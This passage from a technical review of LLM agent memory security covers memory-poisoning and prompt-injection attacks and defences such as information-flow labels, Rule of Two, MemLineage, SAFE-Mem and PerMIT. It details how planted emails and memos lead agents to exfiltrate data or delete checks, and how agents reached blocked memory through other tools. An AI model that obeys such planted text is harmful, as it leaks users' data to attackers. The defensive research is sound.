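A hostile store can report any similarity score, but when results are merged by rank, it can put only one record first, and that record scores $1/60 \approx 0.017$. A record that one honest store ranks first and another ranks second scores $1/60+1/61 \approx 0.033$. Munirathinam simulated two honest stores and one hostile one on 20 queries, returning five records per query. Merging by rank returned none of the hostile store's records. When records were merged by their highest reported similarity score instead, 80% of the returned records came from the hostile store and half of the correct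 ones were lost.

The simulation assumed that the honest stores always ranked the right records at the top. More importantly, the protection is specific to the attacker it was designed for. By default, memorywire copies each record an agent saves to every store. If someone sends an email that gets the agent to save a false claim, all three stores hold it. If all three also rank it first, it scores $3/60 = 0.05$, with the honest stores adding to the false claim's score. A company that had read only the simulation might think its memory is well protected, when it is most exposed to a different attacker.

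### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two widely used rules of thumb are quicker to apply than a map. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "lethal trifecta" in 2025 for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who controls the content can get an agent with all three to send the private data out. Later that year Meta proposed its Agents Rule of Two, under which an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three without starting a new session, a person should supervise it.

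Both rules work well when everything happens in one session. Suppose instead that the company lets an agent sort support mail on Monday. This agent reads untrusted text, but it can't see the code or any secrets, and its only output is a note in team memory. On Tuesday the release agent starts with a fresh context. It holds the key that signs new versions and can publish them, but it never opens the mail. If the company treats team memory as its own trusted data, Monday's agent has one of the dangerous properties, or two if a saved note counts as a change, and Tuesday's has two, so both agents pass. Yet a sentence from Monday's mail can, through the note, influence what Tuesday's agent signs and publishes.

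Starting a new session clears an agent's context but not its store, so malicious content saved in the store remains. XSPI-Bench starts new sessions this way, and 41.9% of its attacks still succeeded.

The rules can handle delayed paths if the company identifies untrusted input by searching backwards through the map. Any store that an outsider's text can reach then counts as untrusted input, however many sessions ago the text arrived. By the same logic, writing to a store that a more powerful agent reads counts as communicating. With these definitions, Tuesday's agent has all three properties and needs supervision under the Rule of Two.

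A serious drawback of this stricter interpretation is that nearly all useful agents with a shared memory would need a person watching them, because almost any such agent will indirectly read some outsider's text. People who have to approve everything stop reading what they approve. Splitting the memory by who can write to it would help. The release agent, for example, could read only notes that developers wrote themselves. A finer-grained approach is to label each piece of text with its origin and enforce limits on what the labelled text may influence.

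The trifecta also misses harms other than data leaks. An agent that can't communicate externally passes, even if a false note leads it to delete a security check. The Rule of Two handles this case better because its third property includes changing state. *Memory Poisoning (Agentic AI)* applies a looser version of the trifecta to retrieval, replacing external communication with output that other agents may read. That isn't Willison's definition, but it would flag the hand-over from Monday's agent to Tuesday's.

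### Testing the paths

Once a map shows that text could travel along a path, a test can show whether an attack would survive it. The test has to run for several sessions, or it will miss attacks that act only after the agent has saved them. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that evaluated attacks across sessions. XSPI-Bench and MemoryDojo have since begun to fill that gap.

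The planted text also has to be where the agent will find it. Under Leong's proposed Retrieval-Fidelity Criterion, a document-retrieval test is valid for memory poisoning only if the agent can retrieve the malicious document through the channel it would use in a real attack. The criterion came out of an earlier trial by Leong in which the index was empty and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview all looked safe. With the document in the index, they sent email to the attacker in one, five and ten of ten runs, respectively.

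A test can also make retrieval too easy, as Leong's did by using an index of only three documents. In the main experiment on defences, 7,536 of 7,816 searches were for at least three results and so returned all three documents.

To test the mail path, the company could reproduce its real setup. A tester would send an email from an outside account to a test mailbox, and the indexing program would collect it on its usual schedule and add it to a copy of the real index with the normal volume of documents. The coding agent would then do ordinary work over several sessions with the network off, before the release agent ran with a simulated publishing tool. Writing the false claim directly into team memory would be quicker, but it would test what an operator could do, and the company wants to know what a stranger with an email account could do.

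The tester should record each stage separately. Xie and colleagues detected writes by comparing the store before and after a session and checking the agent's calls to write tools. They used retrieval logs to see what entered the context, and checked the agent's answers and tool calls for the attacker's goal. Such records make failed attacks informative too. For example, if the claim reached team memory but no later session read it, the attack failed only because of the company's current search settings, and it could succeed after the next update.

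When text can reach an agent by several paths, a successful attack doesn't show which path it took. In 1,480 of Leong's 2,520 attack runs in the defence experiment, the agent searched the document index again during a session that was meant to be harmless, and could have retrieved the attack again. For the models in those runs, Leong couldn't attribute the attack's persistence to memory alone. The company can separate memory from repeated retrieval by deleting the test email from both the mailbox and the index after the first session. If the attack still works, it must have travelled through team memory, the code or some other store that the first session changed. If that store isn't on the map, the test has found a path that the map left out.

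A control run with a harmless email of similar length and subject shows how often the agent would have done the same thing anyway. Leong's control for the defence experiment was less demanding. It had one session and included neither the attacker's address nor the sensitive document, so it could show only that ordinary work didn't set off the detector.

Finally, a few failed attacks are weak evidence that a path is closed. If an attack fails in all of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still extends to 28%, and after 40 straight failures it extends to about 9%. These intervals assume that the test conditions match real use. An attacker who can send a new email every day may need only one success, so cutting an arrow in the path gives a company better grounds for treating it as closed than watching 40 attempts fail.

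## Tracking where remembered text came from and limiting what it may do

Blocking outsiders' text from reaching an agent usually also blocks something useful, such as the bug reports in the support mailbox. A company can instead let the text through, label it with its origin, and restrict what the agent may do after reading it. The release agent could still read a note that began as a customer's email, but it would need a person's approval to publish anything afterwards.

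This approach is called information-flow control. Computer scientists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for computers with many users, and recent designs for agent memory use three of its ideas.

### Lattices, integrity levels and noninterference

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning gives each piece of data a label and arranges the labels in an order. Data with label $a$ may flow to a place with label $b$ only if

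$$a \sqsubseteq b,$$

which means that $b$ is at least as restricted as $a$. A result computed from two inputs gets the least restricted label that covers both, written $a \sqcup b$. Memory systems can often manage with two labels, untainted ($U$) and tainted ($T$), where $U \sqsubset T$. Then $U \sqcup T = T$, so a summary that combines the user's message with a stranger's email is tainted.

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) concerns who may influence what. Let $i(x)$ be the level of trust in a program or file, with higher numbers for more trust. Under Biba's strict rules, a program $s$ may read a file $o$ only if $i(o) \ge i(s)$, and may write to it only if $i(s) \ge i(o)$. The read rule would stop a trusted agent from opening email at all. Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark, which lets the program read anything but lowers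 its level to match:

$$i(s) \leftarrow \min\big(i(s),\, i(o)\big).$$

This suits an agent better because the agent may still read a stranger's email, but from then on it can take only the actions that a stranger's text should be allowed to influence.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), defined noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting everything the first group did would change nothing that the second group observes. For an agent, let $A(u,e)$ be the sensitive actions it takes when the user supplies $u$ and outsiders supply $e$. Outsiders don't interfere if

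$$A(u,e)=A(u,e')$$

for every $u$, $e$ and $e'$. An agent that pays invoices can't satisfy this, because the amount it pays has to depend on the invoice. A practical design therefore also needs a controlled way to raise the trust in some outside text, which researchers call endorsement.

### A policy that spans two sessions

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to an email assistant with long-term memory. In the attack, a stranger sends the user an email, and its text enters memory when the assistant reads the inbox. The text has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health, perhaps many sessions later. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if every personal detail in the message reached the attacker. An automatic search refined the hostile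 email separately for each subject, type of memory and defence.

Their policy sorts tools into sources, which bring in outside text (reading or searching the inbox), and sinks, which send data out (sending, replying and forwarding). Let $\ell(m)$ be the label of a memory entry $m$, and $\ell(s)$ the label of a session $s$. Every session starts with $\ell(s)=U$, and four rules apply:

1. $\ell(s)$ becomes $T$ when the agent uses a source or reads an entry with $\ell(m)=T$.
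2. Once $\ell(s)=T$, it stays $T$ until the session ends.
3. An entry written during $s$ permanently takes the label that $s$ has at that moment.
4. While $\ell(s)=T$, the software blocks every sink.

A proof by contradiction shows that this stops the attack. Suppose the agent reads the hostile email and saves entry $m$ in session $s_1$, and $m$ makes it send the user's data in session $s_2$. By rule 4, $s_2$ must be untainted when the agent sends the data. But the agent used a source in $s_1$ before writing $m$, so rules 1 and 2 taint $s_1$, and rule 3 taints $m$. Session $s_2$ must read $m$ to be influenced by it, and rule 1 then taints $s_2$. This contradicts the requirement that $s_2$ be untainted, so the attack fails.

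This argument doesn't depend on the model or the wording of the email, so a more persuasive email wouldn't help the attacker. The experiments mainly show how much the policy reduces usefulness. The table gives results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. Usefulness is the average success rate over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Type of memory | Attack success: no policy | Attack success: policy | Usefulness: no policy | Usefulness: policy |
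|---|---|---|---|---|
| List that the agent edits | 85% | 0% | 74% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 0% | 94% | 65% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| Recent history kept in context | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% |

With GPT-5-mini, attack success ranged from 15% to 85% without the policy and was again zero with it. Das and colleagues report that each attack figure comes from 60 runs, yet every figure is a multiple of 5%. Repeated runs of the same case probably gave the same result, so the figures may be less precise than those from 60 independent runs.

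Most kinds of task were almost unaffected, but two failed completely, which the averages don't show. One was replying to an email with text that the user had dictated in full. The assistant had to open the inbox to reply, which tainted the session and blocked the reply. By the same reasoning, replies that combine an email with facts from earlier sessions should have failed too. The paper doesn't list these among the failures, and a score of 71% is about what the assistant would get if five of the seven kinds of task succeeded, so it isn't clear why the policy allowed those replies.

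### What FIDES and CaMeL need for persistent memory

Two designs from 2025 apply information-flow control to agents, but mainly within a single session. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, in which one model plans from the user's request without seeing outside text. A second model reads that text but can't call tools, and the planner refers to the second model's results by name without seeing their content. CaMeL attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it. It checks that record before a tool call and can ask the user to confirm.

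FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, labels data and tracks whether the planner's context is still trustworthy. It can keep an untrusted tool result out of that context by storing the result in a variable. A separate model can then answer narrow questions about the result in a fixed format.

Both designs would need additions to protect memory. CaMeL would have to save each value's record with it, combine the records when one memory draws on several values, and restore them at the next read. It would also have to keep remembered text away from the planner. That conflicts with products that load memory into the standing instructions at the start of a session, because the planner reads and trusts those instructions. FIDES would have to store its labels, choose a label for each new entry the model writes, and treat a session as tainted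 from the start if the software has loaded a tainted entry.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested an imitation of this class of defence that assumed memory was clean. Attacks using plainly planted records succeeded in 84% of runs and those using disguised records in 68%, the same rates as with no defence. This result follows from the assumption, so it shows the risk of leaving memory out of the defence and does not indicate a fault in how either system handles a single session.

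### Influence that leaves no copied text

Saving labels isn't enough, because a language model reads its whole context and writes new words, so its output may contain no string from the source. This makes text harder to track than data in an ordinary program, where a tracker can follow the data as it moves from one variable to another.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how a tracker can lose the connection between a text and its effect on the agent. In one, a web page contains a hidden instruction to include a confidential patient note in the agent's memo, reworded in polished language. The memo discloses the diagnosis but shares no exact phrase with the page. In another, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its findings to an outside address instead of running them as code, as it normally would. A search result can affect which tool the agent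 calls even if none of its words appear in the call. In a third, the agent saves a confidential forecast on day 1 and uses it in a report on day 4, but the log of the later session contains no sign of the original document.

Their system, NeuroTaint, looks for such connections after a run has finished. It builds a graph of how text moved through tool calls and memory, and keeps it across sessions. For each sensitive tool call, it compares the arguments with earlier sources by wording and meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces a suspected source with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.

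The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that covered 20 agent frameworks. Its precision $P$, the share of flagged connections that were real, was 0.921. Its recall $R$, the share of real connections that it flagged, was 0.935. Together these give an F1 score of

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=0.928,$$

compared with 0.522 for FIDES. However, Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find. FIDES also has a different job. It can flag any report written after the agent opened a web page, whether or not the page affected the report. Those false alarms lower its F1 score, but a system that blocks attacks may have good reason to accept them.

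NeuroTaint works from a finished log, so it finds a leak only after the email has been sent. A system that blocks actions as they happen can assume, as Das and colleagues do, that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote, or it can estimate the influence and accept some misses. Even with NeuroTaint's recall, the second approach would miss about one in 15 real connections.

### Labels for text the agent wrote itself

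MemLineage, a design by Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, estimates influence. It signs every memory entry cryptographically, so nobody can insert an entry under another writer's name. A signature isn't sufficient, though, because an agent that paraphrases a hostile web page signs the paraphrase as its own work. MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries were in the context when the agent wrote each new one. It gives each such link a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1 for how much the earlier entry $p$ influenced the new entry $c$. With $L=0$ for fully trusted text and $L=3$ for outside text, the new entry's label is

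$$L(c)=\max_{p}\;\mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c)>\theta\,]\;L(p).$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so the entry takes the worst label among the entries that influenced it strongly. The researchers prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of rewriting in which every link's weight exceeds $\theta$.

The label can disappear if a link's weight falls below the threshold $\theta$. Suppose a model estimates the weights and becomes less certain with each summary of a summary, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With $\theta=0.3$, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. MemLineage then treats the entry as trusted, which is its default for entries with no strong link to anything. Ouyang and Hou show that an attack also gets through if the software fails to record the link, or if the hostile source's weight stays below the threshold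 while harmless sources score high. Stricter settings close these gaps in their tests, but one of those settings also blocks a reminder that the user wrote directly.

The main tests gave every entry in the context a weight of 1, which avoids the estimation problem. In these tests, which followed a fixed script with no live model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. In a smaller trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

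Louck's design, TMA-NM, treats anything derived from untrusted text as untrusted, however many times the agent has rewritten it, rather than estimating influence. The software assigns the original label according to the channel the text came through, such as the user's prompt or a web page, and never according to its content. These rules stop an attacker from disguising a record's origin by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or planting several copies that seem to confirm one another.

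The agent may still read an untrusted record and mention it in an answer. But before a consequential action, the software checks whether the key value, such as the payee, came from an untrusted record. In the supplier example, the agent could report the false notice but couldn't pay into the account listed in it. The software would allow the payment only if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's own register and the bank, confirmed the account, or if the user approved that specific payment.

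Across eight models, TMA-NM allowed none of the attacks in 192 runs for each way of planting the record. Louck, who built the test, also built an imitation of MemLineage's approach. The imitation allowed 47% of the disguised attacks when it trusted entries with no strong link by default. With the opposite default, it blocked every record disguised by a summary but still allowed 74% of those repeated by a trusted tool.

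A program checked the central claim in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. It also checked that no single step could break the security condition. The argument that this extends to a memory of any size relies partly on reasoning done by hand.

### Permission that depends on the use

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) restricts which records an agent may read for a given request, whereas the designs discussed so far mostly restrict what it may do after reading a record. Suppose a vendor claims on its web page that the company has approved its product. That page is a proper source for a question about the vendor's claims, but not for one about which products the company has approved.

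SAFE-Mem splits text into separate claims and ranks each by how much it would bind the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule or permission. Each claim $c$ has a kind $\kappa(c)$, which is the rank its content calls for, and an authority $\alpha(c)$, which is the highest rank its source can establish. The agent may use the claim at the lower of the two:

$$\lambda(c)=\min\big(\kappa(c),\alpha(c)\big).$$

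A web page has only enough authority to describe something, while the user has enough to grant a permission. A model reads the user's request and decides what rank $u$ an answer needs, and the search considers only claims $c$ whose rank $\lambda(c)$ is at least $u$. Text from a web page therefore can't serve as the user's preference unless the user endorses it, no matter how many copies an attacker plants.

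This design doesn't try to keep hostile text out of the store. With GPT-4o-mini, 57.6% of attacks were written to memory, but only 2.8% reached the context of the request they targeted. Without a defence, 55.7% reached it. Li and colleagues also rewrote the attacks to target parts of their system, for example by forging the user's signature on a document. This raised attack success by at most 1.4 percentage points.

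Claims also have a scope, which limits whose affairs they can govern. The researchers tested this with MINJA, the attack in which one user of a shared hospital agent plants reasoning that mixes up two patients. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of that code because the wrong patient's identifier came only from another user's records. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the records that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%.

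### Text the planner never sees

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL's approach to memory. The agent that plans and calls tools sees a remembered passage only if the user typed it or someone has approved it. Otherwise, the agent receives a reference that it can pass along but cannot use to read the passage. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted part of the memory. Before releasing a passage to the agent, the software asks for approval, showing the passage with its source and the user's original instruction.

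The researchers prove two properties and check the core of both proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The first is that every argument in a sensitive tool call is either something the user typed exactly or something the user approved exactly for that tool. The other is a weaker form of noninterference. Take two runs, $r_1$ and $r_2$, with the same user input, starting conditions and random choices but different untrusted text. If $D$ is everything the gate displays, including the decisions made there, and $B$ is everything the agent does, then

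$$D(r_1)=D(r_2)\;\Rightarrow\;B(r_1)=B(r_2).$$

Hidden text can therefore affect the agent only by changing something the gate displays. Goguen and Meseguer's condition would rule out any effect, making the memory useless for tasks that depend on what the agent recalls.

The table compares what the four designs do.

| Design | Treatment of text derived from outsiders | What it restricts | What the researchers prove |
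|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Stays untrusted if its estimated influence exceeds a threshold | Sensitive tool calls | The label survives any chain whose links all exceed the threshold |
| TMA-NM | Always stays untrusted | Consequential actions | In a small model, untrusted text can't cause such an action without two trusted confirmations or the user's approval |
| SAFE-Mem | Takes the lowest authority among its sources | Answers and tool calls | Without endorsement, outside text serves only as a description |
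| PerMIT | Hidden from the planner until someone approves it | What the planner reads and passes to tools | Hidden text has no effect beyond what the gate displays |

### Endorsement

Under the rules of Denning and Biba, combining or reading data can lower trust but never raise it. Endorsement deliberately raises trust, so anyone who can trigger it can undo the protection. Louck adopts the principle from earlier work on information flow that only an already trusted party may raise the trust in something, and that untrusted data may never be used as evidence of its own trustworthiness. An email therefore does not become more trusted because it contains the words "verified by finance".

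Under TMA-NM, the user approves a particular tool, payee and amount. The approval works once, and changing the payee afterwards cancels it. The alternative, confirmation by two trusted sources, depends on those sources being independent. When Louck let the attacker control two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source brought the success rate back to zero.

PerMIT's approvals last longer. Once the user approves a value for a tool, the agent may use it with that tool again, for any task. For example, approving an email address for one message also allows later messages to that address. This saves the user from answering the same question again, but TMA-NM's narrower approvals give better protection when the other details of an action matter. PerMIT can also count approvals from many users and release an item to everyone once enough of them agree. Jiang and colleagues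 prove that this form of approval becomes safer as the community grows, under assumptions that include how accurate its members are and how many identities an attacker controls.

In SAFE-Mem, the user endorses a claim by asking the agent to remember it. The endorsement covers only what the user asked the agent to remember, so asking it to keep the settings in a document doesn't endorse the rest of the document. Li and colleagues paired genuine requests with hostile documents. The request raised trust in the claim the user wanted remembered in 90% to 94% of cases and never raised trust in the planted claim.

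All these mechanisms depend on someone's judgement. In the demonstration against Gemini, the assistant saved false memories after a user gave a one-word reply to a harmless-looking question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a user who accepts an assistant's suggestion to remember a web page's recommendation has endorsed the recommendation. PerMIT's display would help a user notice an unfamiliar source, but not check whether an account number is correct.

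PerMIT also allows a language model to make the decision. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Trojan Hippo, no attacks succeeded when the agent's own model or a smaller one did the checking. Those attacks involve sending private data to a stranger, which is probably easier to recognise than a plausible change to a supplier's details.

### How taint spreads and what it costs

If tainted text taints whatever the agent writes next, most of the memory may eventually become tainted, and the agent may no longer be allowed to do much. A simple calculation supports this worry. Suppose a share $p$ of the records is tainted and each session reads $k$ records, chosen independently. The chance that a session becomes tainted is

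$$q=1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 10% of records tainted and eight read per session, $q$ is about 57%. Under the email assistant's rules, everything a tainted session writes afterwards is also tainted. When $k$ is more than 1 and $p$ is between 0 and 1, $q$ is larger than $p$. If sessions write similar numbers of records, new records are therefore tainted more often than old ones, and the tainted share keeps rising. When half of the records are tainted, more than 99% of sessions become tainted. The spread would be slower if searches returned tainted records mostly for certain subjects, and faster if sessions also opened email or web pages directly.

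With Gemini, this policy reduced the email assistant's average usefulness by 23 to 29 percentage points. Das and colleagues also tried storing only what the user typed, which keeps the assistant's own paraphrases out of memory. With search over past conversations, usefulness was 89% and attack success was 5%. The assistant's success at recalling its own earlier suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. For an assistant that mainly answers email, storing only the user's text may be better than blocking replies, though it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

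One answer to the objection is to check each argument of an action instead of the whole session. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted text. Blocking every sensitive action in a tainted context prevented all the tasks from being completed, while checking each argument allowed nine to be completed and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. In some cases the software replaced the attacker's value with a trusted one, for example by taking the payee from a genuine bill.

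The drawback is that an attacker can influence an action without supplying any of its arguments. In the build-script example, the agent's edit deletes a security check and need not contain any words from the attacker's page. A rule that looks for untrusted values in the edit could miss this, but a rule that taints the whole session wouldn't. NeuroTaint's test, which replaces a source with neutral text, is designed to catch such cases, but it runs too late to prevent the edit.

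SAFE-Mem restricts only certain uses of a record. Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with other designs on Dash and colleagues' benchmark. The table shows how often attacks led to a harmful answer or action, and how often the agent later fulfilled the user's requests to remember something.

| Defence | Attack success: GPT-5.6 Terra | Attack success: GPT-4o-mini | Requests remembered: GPT-5.6 Terra | Requests remembered: GPT-4o-mini |
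|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| MemLineage | 24.6% | 45.4% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| TMA-NM | 2.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

This result for TMA-NM differs greatly from Louck's own, in which it allowed 100% of legitimate actions, but both can be right. Louck counted legitimate actions that two trusted sources had confirmed, and actions without such confirmation needed the user's approval. Li and colleagues interpreted TMA-NM as withholding every memory derived from outside text, even for answering questions, whereas the original design restricts actions but lets the agent mention untrusted records. When they tested a version closer to the original, which restricted only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks succeeded, because the benchmark also counts harmful answers as successful attacks. MemLineage scores poorly on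 this benchmark for the same reason.

SAFE-Mem remembered more than an agent with no defence. Li and colleagues credit its sentence-by-sentence labels, which keep a user's request at the user's level of authority even when it arrives alongside outside text. SAFE-Mem also stores the user's wording in a graph that improves retrieval. On a separate test of recalling long conversations with GPT-5.6 Terra, the graph scored 64.9% without the restrictions and 61.3% with them. That 3.6-point drop is far smaller than the email assistant's under the two-session policy, although the tasks were different.

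Keeping text away from the planner can make an agent less useful, because the agent may need to read something before it can decide what to do next. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark, AgentDyn, in which CaMeL scored zero for usefulness on tasks that change as they unfold. PerMIT lets the planner continue with approved text, so it should do better on such tasks, but each new piece of text may need another approval.

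### What the proofs assume

Every proof assumes that the labels are correct. The designs label text by the channel it arrives through, because an attacker can imitate any wording, but the channel can also be misleading. For example, the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put a company's text into the box where the user types. A system that labels by channel would record that text as the user's own and give it the highest trust. TMA-NM limits the damage from one mislabelled source by requiring two independent sources, but this doesn't help when text is mislabelled as the user's.

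The software must also monitor every read and write. A coding agent can open its memory files with an ordinary shell command, which might bypass the code that checks labels. Labels can also be lost through project files, even if the memory system keeps all of its own. For example, a tainted session might change the build script, which a later session then reads as trusted code. Das and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this because it excludes cases where an agent moves tainted content into an untainted write.

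Finally, the proofs about tool calls cover only the actions on a list. The email assistant's list contains tools that send data out. If a coding agent used the same list, it could read the false note and delete the security check without breaking any rule. Adding file edits to the list would cover this case, but an agent with one tainted project note in its memory would then have to ask before almost every edit.

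False advice to a user is the hardest harm to put on such a list. Louck found that planted records kept biasing the agent's answers under every defence, including TMA-NM, which leaves answers unrestricted by design. SAFE-Mem restricts answers, but the agent may still report a false claim as something a web page contains, and a user may believe it. If the claim includes a false account number and the user types it into a payment request, both TMA-NM and PerMIT will treat the number as the user's own input.

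## Filtering, separating and repairing stores

Label-based policies need software that watches every read and write. Products that save memories as plain sentences don't have it. Most other defences are simpler. They filter text, warn the model, take away a tool, restrict who can write to a store, or clean the store after an attack. Each of these can work only if the hostile text passes through the point where the defence acts.

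### Six defences against one attack

Leong compared six defences on nine open-weight models against the attack in which a false compliance memo gets an agent to save a rule about copying email to an outside address. Each model went through the four sessions 40 times with each defence and 40 times with none. An equal number of control runs without the attack brought the total to 5,040.

Two of the defences filtered the user's request, and two filtered the documents that the index search returned, one with a classifier built from 60 examples and the other with a small language model acting as a judge. Another defence was a hardened system prompt with four security rules, including never to email an address the user hadn't supplied in the current session. The last defence removed the tool that recalls a saved fact but kept one that lists the names of saved facts.

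| Defence | Where it acts | Attack success: all nine models | Attack success: seven models with reproducible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Relevance filter | User's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Injection classifier | User's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Injection classifier | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small judge model | Retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt | System prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
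| No recall tool | Tool list | 11.1% | 0% |

Nearly every model emailed the attacker either in all 40 runs or in none, so these percentages are mostly fractions of the nine models. For example, 88.9% is eight models out of nine. The hardened prompt's apparent benefit comes from a single model, and Leong couldn't later reproduce that model's vulnerability on the same machine. He chose the nine models because they had fallen for the attack in a trial, so the table is a comparison of defences, not an estimate of how many models are vulnerable.

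The user's request was harmless and the memo came through the index, so the filters on the request could not detect the memo. A better classifier in the same place would also have missed it.

The document filters received the memo but let it through every time. It was written in formal regulatory language and looked like an ordinary policy. Leong replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, which missed the memo in all 80 further runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro served as judges, each flagged the memo in all 50 of its trials and raised no false alarms on harmless compliance documents.

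So checking retrieved documents can work if the judge is capable enough, but this test was narrow. Leong showed the judges the same memo 50 times, drew the harmless documents from a set of only ten, and didn't connect the judges to a running agent. The memo also contained an instruction to send data out. If a document instead contained only a false account number, a judge that saw nothing else might have no way to tell that the number was wrong.

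The seven models received the hardened prompt at the right moment but followed the stored rule anyway. In Leong's other experiment, GPT-5.1 did obey a prohibition on email rules from memory, so a warning in the prompt may help with some models, but it needs to be tested on each one.

### Other routes to the same text

Removing the recall tool stopped eight of the nine models from emailing the attacker. The ninth, QwQ-32B, never emailed the attacker when no defence was in place, but did so in every run once the tool was removed. Leong couldn't reproduce this result, but it led him to look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

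With the recall tool removed, three models hosted on Amazon's Bedrock service emailed the attacker. Mistral Large 3 did so in 97.5% of runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 55% and GLM-5 in 32.5%. Mistral Large 3 read the saved rule's name from the list of names, then searched the document index for the rule's content. GPT-OSS-120B came across the memo again during one of the unrelated sessions and sent the email before the final session began.

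A further experiment removed different tools in the last session only. The table shows how many runs ended with an email to the attacker.

| Change in the last session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No recall tool | 0 of 95 | 74 of 99 |
| No recall tool or list of names | 17 of 99 | 45 of 100 |
| Recall tool present but always returns nothing | 0 of 85 | 0 of 210 |
| No recall tool or index search | 0 of 173 | 0 of 285 |
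| None of the three tools | 0 of 194 | 0 of 253 |

In all 136 successful attacks, the agent had searched the index during the last session. After Leong also removed the index search, no attack succeeded in 905 runs. A software error had corrupted the saved rule in these runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the comparison clearly shows that the index was the second route.

When the recall tool was present but returned nothing, neither model searched the index. The models may have treated an empty result as an answer, whereas without the tool they looked for another way to finish the task. Returning an empty result isn't a dependable fix, since a Qwen model in a separate study still sent the email after its recall tool returned nothing.

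A defence therefore has to cover every route through which an agent can retrieve the same text. For a coding agent, that includes the memory files, the document index, the project files and any shell command that can open them. The map of stores described earlier would show these routes.

Leong also tried cleaning the recalled text instead of withholding it. His filter deleted forwarding instructions and any email address that wasn't in the user's current message. Attack success fell from 100% to 0% on three models, with 40 runs each. But the filter didn't check documents from the index, and an attacker could probably get past it by disguising an address. The filter would also delete a colleague's address that the user had asked the agent to remember.

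It is not known how much either approach reduces an agent's usefulness. With the recall tool removed, the models still attempted every ordinary email task, but those tasks didn't require memory. An agent that can't recall anything loses most of the benefit of having a memory.

### Misleading tests of document filters

Many published filters for document indexes report near-perfect detection, and two studies explain why we should be careful with such results.

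Kumar and Sahaym examined the planted passages that researchers use to test filters. PoisonedRAG copies a question into each passage it plants. A filter that checked only for this question caught every planted passage from Natural Questions and wrongly blocked 2.5% of legitimate documents. A filter can therefore do very well on this test without detecting false claims.

A rebuilt version of RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19.1% of planted passages when they contained a copy of the question and 76.3% when that copy was deleted. With the copy deleted, the first stage of another filter, TrustRAG, missed only 7.0%, but it also blocked about 15% of legitimate documents.

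TrustRAG had a different weakness. In a medical index, its first stage caught all the planted passages when they were shorter than the genuine documents, but missed 82.7% of them after the researchers padded them to normal length with shuffled words.

Kumar and Sahaym distinguish ranking documents by suspicion from deciding which to block, and their own filter shows why. It gives each document a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. On the padded medical passages, it still scored a planted passage higher than an honest document about 95% of the time, but it missed 98.6% of the planted passages because their scores had fallen below the threshold. Reporting only the ranking would have hidden this failure. Resetting the threshold to block 5% of honest documents would have cut the misses to 32.1%.

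Of the 21 published evaluations in the survey, at least eight used passages that contained the question, and five used passages that stood out by length or repetition. Twelve didn't report how many honest documents the filter blocked at the threshold it used. The paper's own tests used only 40 questions for each of four indexes, so the individual miss rates are less certain than the general problem.

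In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) looked at what happens after filtering. They recorded the answer to each question with and without planted text, and with and without a defence, so they could count both the false answers a defence prevented and those it introduced.

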